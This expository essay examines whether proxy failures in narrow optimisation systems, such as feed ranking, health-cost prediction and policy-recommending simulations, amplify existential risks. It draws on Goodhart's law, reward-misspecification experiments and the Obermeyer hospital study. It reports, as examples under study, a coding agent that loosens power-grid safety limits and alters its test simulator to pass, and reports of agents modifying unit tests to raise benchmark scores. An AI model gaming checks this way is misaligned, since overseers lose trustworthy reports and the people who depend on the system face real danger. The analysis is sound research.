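# Whether narrow optimisation failures can amplify other existential risks

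## What does it mean for a narrow system to amplify an existential risk?

Much of the software that ranks, routes, prices and recommends is built to raise or lower a number. Its owners want something hard to measure, such as well-informed readers or safe roads, so their engineers choose a quantity they can measure instead. Sometimes the number improves while the thing people wanted gets worse. Such failures are common and mostly small, and few people think a badly chosen score for ranking videos could end civilisation by itself. Less obviously, these failures could make other dangers worse, for example by raising the chance of nuclear war or leaving a population less able to cope with a pandemic.

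For a long time, researchers in the two closest fields largely overlooked this possibility. Those who studied threats to humanity's survival wrote mostly about machines far more capable than any that existed, while those who studied the harms of existing AI wrote about unfair decisions and misinformation. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) observed that work on present harms rarely, if ever, discussed existential threats, and they tried to connect the two subjects. Their paper is the closest thing to a founding text on this question, though it also covers much else.

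### Existential risks and the factors behind them

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's ...", and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt his wording. The definition covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Nuclear war is a standard example, because the nuclear winter that might follow could cause a famine large enough to threaten the species. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not meet the definition if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

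Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The dystopia clause especially depends on a view of what a good future would have been, and *Democratising Risk* urges scholars in the field to be open about the moral assumptions in their analyses. The disagreement changes little for most of the hazards discussed here, because extinction counts under any of these definitions, but it matters more for surveillance and repression.

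An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example. It might well leave humanity's prospects intact, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

Ord measures a factor by subtraction. Take the total existential risk over some period with the factor at its present level, then subtract the total risk with the factor at the lowest level anyone could bring it to. If X is an existential catastrophe from any source and f is the level of the factor:

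contribution of the factor = Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest attainable level)

Ord asks readers to suppose they knew that the great powers would not fight each other for a hundred years, and to consider how much of their estimate of existential risk would then disappear. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes his own answer of about a tenth. He puts total risk over the century at about one in six, so great-power war contributes more than a percentage point. Both figures are his personal judgements. The same method can be applied to other cases, and it lets us compare a background condition with a direct threat, such as an asteroid, in the same unit.

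*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* criticises the distinction between risks and risk factors on the grounds that if Y raises the probability of X, then X also raises the probability of Y, because both statements amount to Pr(X, Y) > Pr(X) Pr(Y). The algebra is right, so a correlation is not enough to show amplification. Something other than the hazard must cause an increase in the hazard's probability, or in the damage it does once it occurs. For example, a polarised country might use social media heavily and also handle a pandemic badly. Unless the social media use contributes to the poor handling, changing the ranking software would not reduce deaths from the pandemic.

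### Proxies, and what "narrow" describes

A navigation app illustrates the remaining terms. Drivers want to arrive safely, without much trouble to themselves or to the people whose streets they use. The app's designers cannot measure all of that, so they have it minimise predicted travel time. Travel time is the proxy objective, the measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. This usually works well enough, but suppose a wildfire approaches a town and the residents leave the roads nearest to it. The app predicts short travel times on the empty roads, so it directs drivers towards the fire. This is a proxy failure, in which a system does well on its proxy objective but badly on the intended goal. Technical papers also call such cases "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

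The app is a narrow optimisation system, meaning one that selects actions to improve a fixed objective in a limited task. "Narrow" here describes the task, though it used to describe the machine. In the literature that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw on, narrow AI means AI that falls short of artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. That definition no longer covers the right cases, because a company can take a general-purpose language model, which also writes software and drafts contracts, and set it to order posts by predicted clicks. If "narrow" still referred to the model, replacing an old ranking program with a language model would exclude the feed from the discussion, even though its objective and the resulting errors would be unchanged.

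So the term has to describe the system's objective and task, however capable the underlying model is. The definition excludes systems that pursue open-ended goals or gather power for themselves. Those systems raise separate worries, and the argument about narrow systems does not depend on any of those worries being correct.

### Where the destructive force comes from

In the wildfire example the app did not light the fire. It had no power to burn anything, and it could still make the difference between a frightening evening and a mass-casualty event. Disaster researchers have a vocabulary for this, which Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, brought into the study of existential risk. They write:

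existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. Vulnerability is the weakness in human systems that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. Their example is an earthquake, which becomes a risk only if there are buildings or institutions it can bring down and they stand in an earthquake zone. In the burning town, the fire is the hazard, the drivers' reliance on a single measure of a good route is a vulnerability, and the number of cars on the road near the flames is the exposure.

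The formula has no units, and Liu and colleagues use it to classify weaknesses, not to calculate. Because its terms are multiplied, a 20% increase in vulnerability raises the product as much as a 20% increase in the hazard, so a system that only increases vulnerability can matter as much as one that worsens the hazard. The product is also zero if any term is zero, so a narrow system can amplify existential risk only if the hazard poses some existential risk. Someone who doubts that climate change could ever destroy humanity's potential should equally doubt that bad ranking software could make it do so.

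Some conceivable hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, would be so large that defences would hardly matter. Liu and colleagues accept that people can manage these only by dealing with the hazard itself. For other hazards, the response matters a great deal. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, treats an insufficient ability to learn about a threat and respond to it as one of the conditions for extinction, while allowing that some catastrophes would overwhelm any present defence. Most of the case for amplification concerns the many hazards for which a competent response would change the outcome.

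Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some follow simply from existing, like the need for food and air. Others come from omission (the lack of an asteroid defence programme) or from deliberate choice (keeping missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false). Proxy failures belong to a fourth category, which they call "active" and compare with negligence in law, because people did act but specified the action badly. Their examples include staple crops that have become uniform across the world under competitive pressure, so that a single engineered disease could destroy them, and an ingrained distrust of authorities that undercuts disaster response. The crop example closely resembles proxy failure, since growers and markets select for yield and price, and resilience is lost because nobody measures it.

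Their example of narrow AI fits less well, because nothing goes wrong with the system's objective. They imagine surveillance that combines automatic hacking, remote sensing, data analysis and autonomous drones. Such a system might remove one existential risk by helping the world to catch someone engineering a pandemic. It might also help a totalitarian regime to find and repress its opponents, which they count as creating a new existential risk, particularly if the regime has advanced weapons. And it might destabilise nuclear deterrence by revealing the position of forces that their owners had thought safe. The example shows that one technology can lower one danger and raise others, so we learn little about total risk by assessing a single hazard. But the surveillance works as its buyers intend, and the harm comes from who uses it and how their rivals react.

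### The graph of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, whose paper gave the subject its present shape, propose that already documented effects of AI can act as existential risk factors, making familiar sources of catastrophe more likely, even without general intelligence. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. They assemble published work on each effect into a causal graph, which has current and near-term AI on the left. The middle shows what AI affects, namely cybersecurity, social media, and relations between states, between states and large companies, and between states and citizens. Next to these is a box of general factors, including compromised political decision-making and the diversion of resources away from existential risks. The hazards are on the right and include nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and unaligned general AI. Coloured lines mark seven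 kinds of causal link.

Only part of this concerns proxy failure. The last column below shows which part, using the definition given earlier. The authors do not make this distinction.

| Link in the graph | How it is supposed to work | Proxy failure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rivalry draws resources away from other dangers and rewards haste in building advanced AI | No |
| Great-power war | Tension between states encourages them to build or use nuclear and biological weapons | No |
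| Deliberate misuse | People use AI to design pathogens or target disinformation | No |
| Carbon emissions | Training large models consumes energy | No, it is a cost of computing under any objective |
| Surveillance | Monitoring makes a stable repressive regime more feasible | No, the tools do what their buyers want |
| Lobbying and regulation | Powerful technology companies hamper political decisions | No |
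| Changed collective behaviour | Social media ranked for engagement distorts public knowledge and judgement | Yes |

A company is not a narrow optimisation system, though the lobbying row is arguable because a company that maximises profit also follows a measure that departs from what society wants. If the term included companies, it would cover most of economic life.

Narrow systems can amplify existential risk through their effect on collective behaviour. Social media platforms optimise for measures like time spent and engagement. Emotionally charged material scores well on these, so the systems promote it, and polarisation and misinformation grow. The public and its representatives then find it harder to agree on what is happening and what to do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect this to matter most for hazards whose severity depends on how ordinary people behave. In a pandemic, for instance,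 quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on public trust. Their graph connects social media to biological risk, environmental risk and political decision-making in general.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cautiously suggest that an effect which reaches more hazards may contribute more to total risk. By that count, they would study relations between states before this route, because those relations affect five of the six sources of risk. They rightly call such inferences "speculative at best", since counting the arrows in their diagram ignores how strong each effect is. An arrow for a route that adds one chance in ten looks the same as an arrow for a route that adds one in ten million. They give no probabilities and leave numerical estimates, which they expect to be difficult, to future work. They also say that they do not aim to weigh AI's good effects against its bad ones, though AI might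 help people plan and coordinate responses to the same dangers.

### The argument in steps

With the arms races and the deliberate misuse removed, the case for amplification by narrow systems comes down to five steps.

1. Designers give a system a proxy objective that departs from what people want.
2. Organisations use the system so widely, or for such important decisions, that its errors affect more than its individual users.
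3. Those errors make a hazard more likely or weaken the defences against it.
4. The hazard strikes.
5. The damage becomes permanent, through extinction, through a collapse without recovery, or through lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change a harmful arrangement even if they recognise it.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list. Wrong proxies in widely used systems are easy to find. Most of the dispute is about whether their errors reach a hazard, and permanence has almost no precedent to study. An unstated assumption of the list is that nobody notices and fixes the bad proxy before the hazard arrives.

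Let h be the probability that a certain hazard strikes this century, and d the probability that, once it has struck, the damage becomes permanent. The risk from that hazard is h × d. If h is 10% and d is 1%, both invented figures, the risk is 0.1%. If proxy failures weakened the response enough to raise d to 1.2%, the risk would rise to 0.12%. That is a relative increase of a fifth and an absolute increase of one chance in 5,000. Writers who report only one of these figures can make the same effect look grave or trivial.

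The result also depends on the comparison. Ord's subtraction needs a world in which the factor is at its lowest attainable level. For a failing system, that could be a world where the same system has a better objective or a world without the system. A flood-warning program might miss some villages because its designers scored it on the number of people reached. It does harm compared with the same program given a better objective, but it may have saved thousands of lives compared with having no program. Proxy failures can therefore add to existential risk even if the systems that have them reduce it overall.

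### Three claims of different strength

People who say that narrow systems amplify existential risk may mean any of three things, and evidence that supports one can be far too weak to support another.

The weakest claim is that some amplification exists. One route by which all five steps could plausibly happen is enough to support it, and the effect may be minute. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for this claim. Accepting it concedes little, since almost any large change in how societies inform and govern themselves will slightly shift the odds of some disaster.

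That the amplification is large is a stronger claim. Supporting it requires estimates of how much the errors change the hazard or the response, how many systems share them, and how much of the effect would remain after people had adapted. A causal graph or a list of vivid failures cannot provide these estimates.

The boldest claim is that the problem deserves priority over other work. Writers on existential risk often judge priorities by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little effort others are already making). Ord's measure of a factor's contribution covers only importance. *A critique of The Precipice* criticises Ord for devoting hardly any effort to tractability, although he admits that it is a key parameter. Anyone who moved straight from "this adds a lot of risk" to "work on this first" would make the same omission.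 Accounting for tractability could raise or lower a problem's priority. Great-power rivalry may contribute far more risk than any ranking algorithm, yet outsiders may be able to do little about it, whereas a company can change the objective of its own software if it wants to.

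## When does pursuing a proxy leave things worse than before?

Most systems that use a proxy are still worth having, as the navigation app is on an ordinary day. So the case for amplification requires both an imperfect measure and a point at which doing better on that measure means doing worse on what people wanted.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither wording explains why the collapse happens or how much harm follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

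Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a score is true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally along a bell curve. Someone who scores ten points above average will, on average, be only five points above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The coach will be disappointed in the same way, but will still do better than one who picks at random.

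Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores leads to conditions unlike those in which the measure worked. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so readings that tracked storm damage in ordinary weather stop tracking it in a severe storm. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

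Causal Goodhart occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a planner might site windmills using a map of wind speeds, but the windmills then slow the wind and make the map wrong. It can also happen with language models, which companies often train against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how a reward model could learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be long. Training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

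Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the bounty led to more cobras than before.

Of these examples, only the cobras clearly leave people worse off than when they started. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, objects that the regressional kind hardly resembles what Goodhart was talking about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection matters here because someone who counts every regressional disappointment as a proxy failure will find many failures that do very little harm.

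El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure does nothing for the true goal, and strong when it damages that goal. They prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between goal and measure takes extreme values. High scores still reflect plenty of real quality if errors are nearly always mild, but if a few errors are enormous, the highest scores come mostly from those errors, and pushing the score further selects for whatever causes the errors.

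### A theorem about omitted values

A proxy often differs from the real goal because its designers left things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so not every combination is possible. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy step by step until it can go no higher.

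They prove that, under two conditions, the machine eventually pushes true value below any given level. Loosely, the first condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring true value below that level before the attribute reaches its minimum. The result holds whatever method the machine uses and whichever attributes the designers pick, provided they leave at least one out.

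In an invented example, a city provides services, s, and holds reserves, r, such as spare hospital beds and stored medicine. Its resources limit s + r to 10. True value is ln(s) + ln(r), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last, and running out of either is ruinous. The proxy counts only s.

| Stage | s | r | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with six units idle | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
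| Idle resources all spent on services | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Reserves partly converted | 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| Reserves nearly gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| One further step | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

While the system uses up the idle resources, the proxy and true value rise together, and true value doubles. An evaluator who studied only this period would think the proxy an excellent guide. After that, every extra unit of s comes out of r, and true value starts to fall immediately. It stays above its starting level until s reaches about 9.58. Beyond that point, very small gains in the proxy cause the largest losses. Raising s from 9.9 to 9.99, a gain of less than 1%, lowers true value from −0.01 to −2.30.

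So early success is misleading because it comes from slack, the room to improve s without taking anything from r. We can't use it to predict what the system will do once that slack is gone.

Removing either condition prevents the collapse. If true value were s + r, a unit of services would always make up for a lost unit of reserves, so converting one into the other would do no harm. If a law kept r at 1 or above, the worst outcome would be (9, 1), which is worth 2.20 and is still better than the start.

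Most narrow systems have a limit of this second sort because they control only a small part of the world. Software that ranks posts, for example, cannot sell a hospital's medicine. The theorem's unlimited fall is therefore a poor forecast of what a ranking program or pricing tool will do by itself. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also points out that work on Goodhart's law, including this theorem, has not directly addressed which models would be informative about extinction.

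Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a content-ranking system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy covers only the first two. As the system optimises this proxy, overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually turns negative whichever two attributes the proxy covers. The numbers are hypothetical.

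A proxy that omits nothing can also cause a large loss if it slightly rewards the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step, one-twentieth of the reward for the final goal. In the paper's example, a system that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The system gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step, so it never pursues the goal.

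All of this assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value can keep rising if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. This is hard to arrange because the designers would need to protect many things they have not listed. They also show that people can get steady improvement by regularly revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. At (8, 2), an extra unit of reserves is worth about four times as much as one of services. A city that checked would redirect the system towards reserves and could reach (5, 5), the best available outcome, worth 3.22. Revising the proxy requires a system that does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

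### Why a weak system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe alone

The theorem does not distinguish a harmful mistake from a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to draw this distinction for objectives that score outcomes regardless of how a system brings them about.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy that contains no information about the world or about what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The robot is useless but harmless, so people are roughly as well off as before. The second baseline is the result when a highly capable system pursues an arbitrary objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. They expect this to be far worse, since the system would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Performance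 is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two baselines.

The main illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random probably wouldn't even get a change accepted.

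The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every such trick in advance. The paper's central theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain. In simplified form:

information needed ≥ (1 / a) × D

Here a is a capable system's average chance, across the environments it might face, of bringing about the single outcome that is easiest to reach. D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Any single safe outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/a safe outcomes as a contingency plan. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any designer could supply.

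This estimate is informal and depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that the designers want at least an even chance of a safe one, and that a is one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is too little to be much of an obstacle. It becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that or much harder to reach. The theorem also assumes that the system can't infer anything about other outcomes from knowing whether one is good. The paper extends the theorem to systems that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argues, again informally, that the difficulty would remain.

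Their results on limited capability are more relevant to narrow systems. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from competence. They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", which says that under a mild condition, some objective combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the harmless baseline, however little information the designers can supply. A moderately capable system can thus be both safe and useful with an objective that would be disastrous in a much more capable one.

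This is reassuring about software that can only reorder a list or suggest a route, since few of its possible actions could bring the world near the threshold. It is less reassuring when a company gives a narrow objective to a powerful coding agent with access to a power grid, because the agent has many more ways to do harm.

### What changes when a second hazard strikes

Neither theorem separates the harm a system does from harm done by something else, such as an epidemic. The second kind of harm is what matters for amplification, and the city example can be extended to include it.

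Suppose the system has converted some of the reserves into services and reached (8.9, 1.1). True value is 2.28, well above the city's initial 1.39, so an auditor would judge the system a success. Then an epidemic destroys one unit of reserves, and the city falls to (8.9, 0.1), where true value is −0.12. Without the system, the same epidemic would have taken the city from (2, 2) to (2, 1), where true value is 0.69, so the system left the city worse off in the epidemic even though it had made it better off in ordinary times.

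The system did not need much capability to do this. It never came close to causing a disaster, and if it had stopped at (8, 2), the city would have been better off in the epidemic as well, with a value of 2.08. The harm arose because the proxy left out what people would need when the hazard struck. Resources that sit unused in a normal year are easy to leave out, because cutting them immediately improves most measures of performance. Estimating how often real systems do this requires empirical evidence beyond this arithmetic.

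The reassurance about weak systems also depends on people being able to go back to managing as they did before. Marklund and colleagues' harmless baseline for the power grid is the grid as its current human operators run it. If the company has since dismissed those operators, an agent that does nothing could be dangerous during a storm.

### Limiting the optimisation

If the damage comes from pushing a proxy too far, an obvious remedy is to stop sooner, and engineers who train language models already do this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens otherwise by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimising against an imperfect copy of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, then declined. Early stopping ends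 training before that decline. Engineers can also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

Both methods limit what a system can do, including the good it can do. In the city example, halting at s = 6 gives a value of 2.48 when 2.77 was available, and halting at s = 9 gives 2.20 with half the reserves gone. Engineers can instead keep repairing the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that the gains shrink with each round.

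Gao and colleagues could see where the peak was because they had the gold model, which nobody has outside an experiment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses this fact to support a "principled limit" on optimisation. It argues that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether this gap is harmless or ruinous depends on its extreme values. Later work added a benign case, in which optimisation remains useful because the goal varies more at the extremes than the gap does. But developers cannot write the true goal as a formula, so they cannot know which case they are in or when further optimisation will become harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that they should stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or cap the model's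 capacity so that it cannot be optimised too far.

The argument is mainly about the risk that general-purpose systems will escape human control, which goes well beyond narrow systems. The part that also applies to narrow systems supports some limit on pursuing a proxy but doesn't help in choosing one, because if the breaking point can't be known in advance, neither can the size of a sufficient margin. The argument treats the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose systems, but the mathematical results behind this cover only particular families of distributions. Developers of a narrow system can sometimes do better by separately measuring a few of the things the proxy omits and stopping when those begin to fall.

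In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their measured curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy, which the models in their experiments were too weak to do. Marklund and colleagues now cite reports of coding agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Even a system that optimises weakly can do widespread harm if enough people depend on it. A well-documented case comes from American hospitals, many of which run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The hospitals choose patients using commercial software that predicts who will need the most care.

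Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes for one such product at a large academic hospital. Their main sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

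The researchers then compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. If the score had measured need properly, the two groups should have been about equally sick.

The choice of proxy caused the problem. The software predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Cost therefore reflected access as well as illness, and access was, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, an additional cause that the designers ignored. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so the usual checks would not have revealed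 the problem. It became visible only when someone compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software automatically selected for help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the bias the share would have been 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that these programmes have limited places, so a healthier patient who gets in can displace a sicker one.

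The repair was fairly simple. According to the trade outlet HealthExec, the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They also set up an unpaid collaboration to continue the work. The later study found that its tool could identify the least biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Finding the fault had been much harder, because outside researchers rarely get access to the workings of commercial software.

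The optimisation here was weak, since the software only predicted a number and the hospital acted on it. The harm was large because so many people received scores based on the same proxy. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, gives a figure of 70 million Americans a year for this product alone. Industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that tools of this type cover roughly 200 million. A cost target that looked reasonable to a whole industry could misdirect care across the country, while a fault in one hospital's own spreadsheet would have affected only that hospital.

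The study compared the software with a version that had a better target, so it does not show that patients were worse off than they would have been with no programme. It also did not examine any wider hazard. Untreated chronic illness would plausibly make a population more vulnerable in a pandemic, but how much this error added is unknown.

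## What can go wrong when an algorithm recommends public policy?

The hospital software scored individual patients under a programme that people had already designed. A policy-recommending algorithm helps with the design itself by searching for or ranking public policies by a stated objective and presenting the result to decision-makers. A bad objective could then shape the rules for a whole population, including those that prepare it for disasters.

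### How the search works

An algorithm that recommends policy needs a model of the world, which may be a simulator or a record of what happened under past policies. Designers list the policies open to the government, such as every combination of tax rates, and write an objective, a formula that scores each outcome. A search program then tries policies, repeatedly adjusts them to raise the score, and recommends one, which an official accepts, amends or rejects. Mistakes can enter at any step, but those in the simulator and the objective are especially serious because the search favours any policy that scores well, including one that does so only because of a mistake.

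In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small version of the whole sequence, without the official. In their simulated economy, four or ten people move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some are more skilled than others, so incomes differ. Both the people and the government learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring a higher numerical reward. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the government sets tax rates for seven income brackets in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. The simulation shares the revenue equally among everyone.

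One of the two objectives they tried for the government is:

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 − G × N / (N − 1), where N is the number of people and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality equals 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything. With four people, the learned taxes scored 12% higher than taxes from the Saez formula, a leading result in tax theory. With ten people, the gain was 8.6%. The learned taxes scored higher even though high earners discovered they could pay less by bunching their income into certain years.

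This objective has no term for effort. If everyone worked twice as long and earned a tenth more, the score would rise by a tenth. The problem is limited because the simulated people dislike work and choose how much to do. The other objective subtracts labour. Both objectives omit public services, the natural environment and the ability to withstand a shock. A government in this economy would gain nothing from holding reserves, because the revenue goes straight back to the people and no disasters happen. Zheng and colleagues describe the results as a first step that is not ready for use as real policy.

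### The same method in an epidemic

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the method to COVID-19 in the United States. In their simulation, the governments of the fifty states and Washington, D.C. choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government chooses direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Each government has the objective:

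F = αH + (1 − α)E

The health index H falls as people die, and the economic index E rises with output. The priority on health, α, is a number between 0 and 1, which Trott and colleagues calibrated from the restrictions governments imposed. The learned restrictions were tighter than the real ones at first and loosened sooner. They led to fewer simulated deaths and higher average unemployment, and the federal score rose by 4.7%.

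The recommendation depended heavily on α. At the calibrated setting, the simulated federal government paid out an average of $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues multiplied its relative weight on health by four, it paid out $4.4 trillion, more than 120 times as much. Epidemiologists can't measure the right value of α, because it expresses how much a society is willing to give up to prevent deaths.

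The objective leaves out long illness, lost schooling and public trust. Trott and colleagues suggest that a fuller version could include available intensive-care beds, business failures and inequality. Their simulator also simplifies the epidemic. The virus has one variant, nobody catches it twice, and infections never cross state lines. Simulated restrictions work as well after a year as in the first week, although Trott and colleagues note that people may tire of them and stop complying.

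Such gaps could matter because the learned policy shifted strongly towards looser restrictions as time passed, apart from its response to infections and vaccinations. That may suit an epidemic with one variant, but if a deadlier variant arrived late, the policy would already favour loosening when tighter restrictions were needed. Trott and colleagues could spot this because they had deliberately used a simple model with readable weights. They suggest that a practitioner might reduce or remove the policy's reliance on elapsed time, and they do not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

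### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments

Researchers can learn what a wrong objective does only if they know the right one, which is possible in a simulator. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote a "true" reward for each of four existing simulators to represent what the designers want. They also wrote nine flawed proxies, trained controllers on the proxies alone and scored the results on the true reward.

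The simulators covered road traffic, an epidemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari flying game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some used a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commuting time, and others measured the right quantity over too small an area.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
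|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
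| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the controllers' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. Other increases in capability could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the smoothness proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although a larger network had not lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

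In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a ramp and the proxy is average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were on the main road and no longer had to brake, but average commuting time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

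In the epidemic, the proxy included health and the economy but omitted political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resist strict rules when they see little illness.

This example fits awkwardly with concerns about existential risk, because the supposedly worse controller contained the epidemic better. It would have weakened the response only if public resistance had undone the gains, which the experiment did not test. The diabetes case is similar. The larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, at about $0.32 a unit, and Pan and colleagues judged it from the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. So in two of the five failures, the proxy favoured health more than the "true"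 reward did. The experiments are good evidence that extra capability can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one without much warning, but much weaker evidence that such failures tend to make hazards worse.

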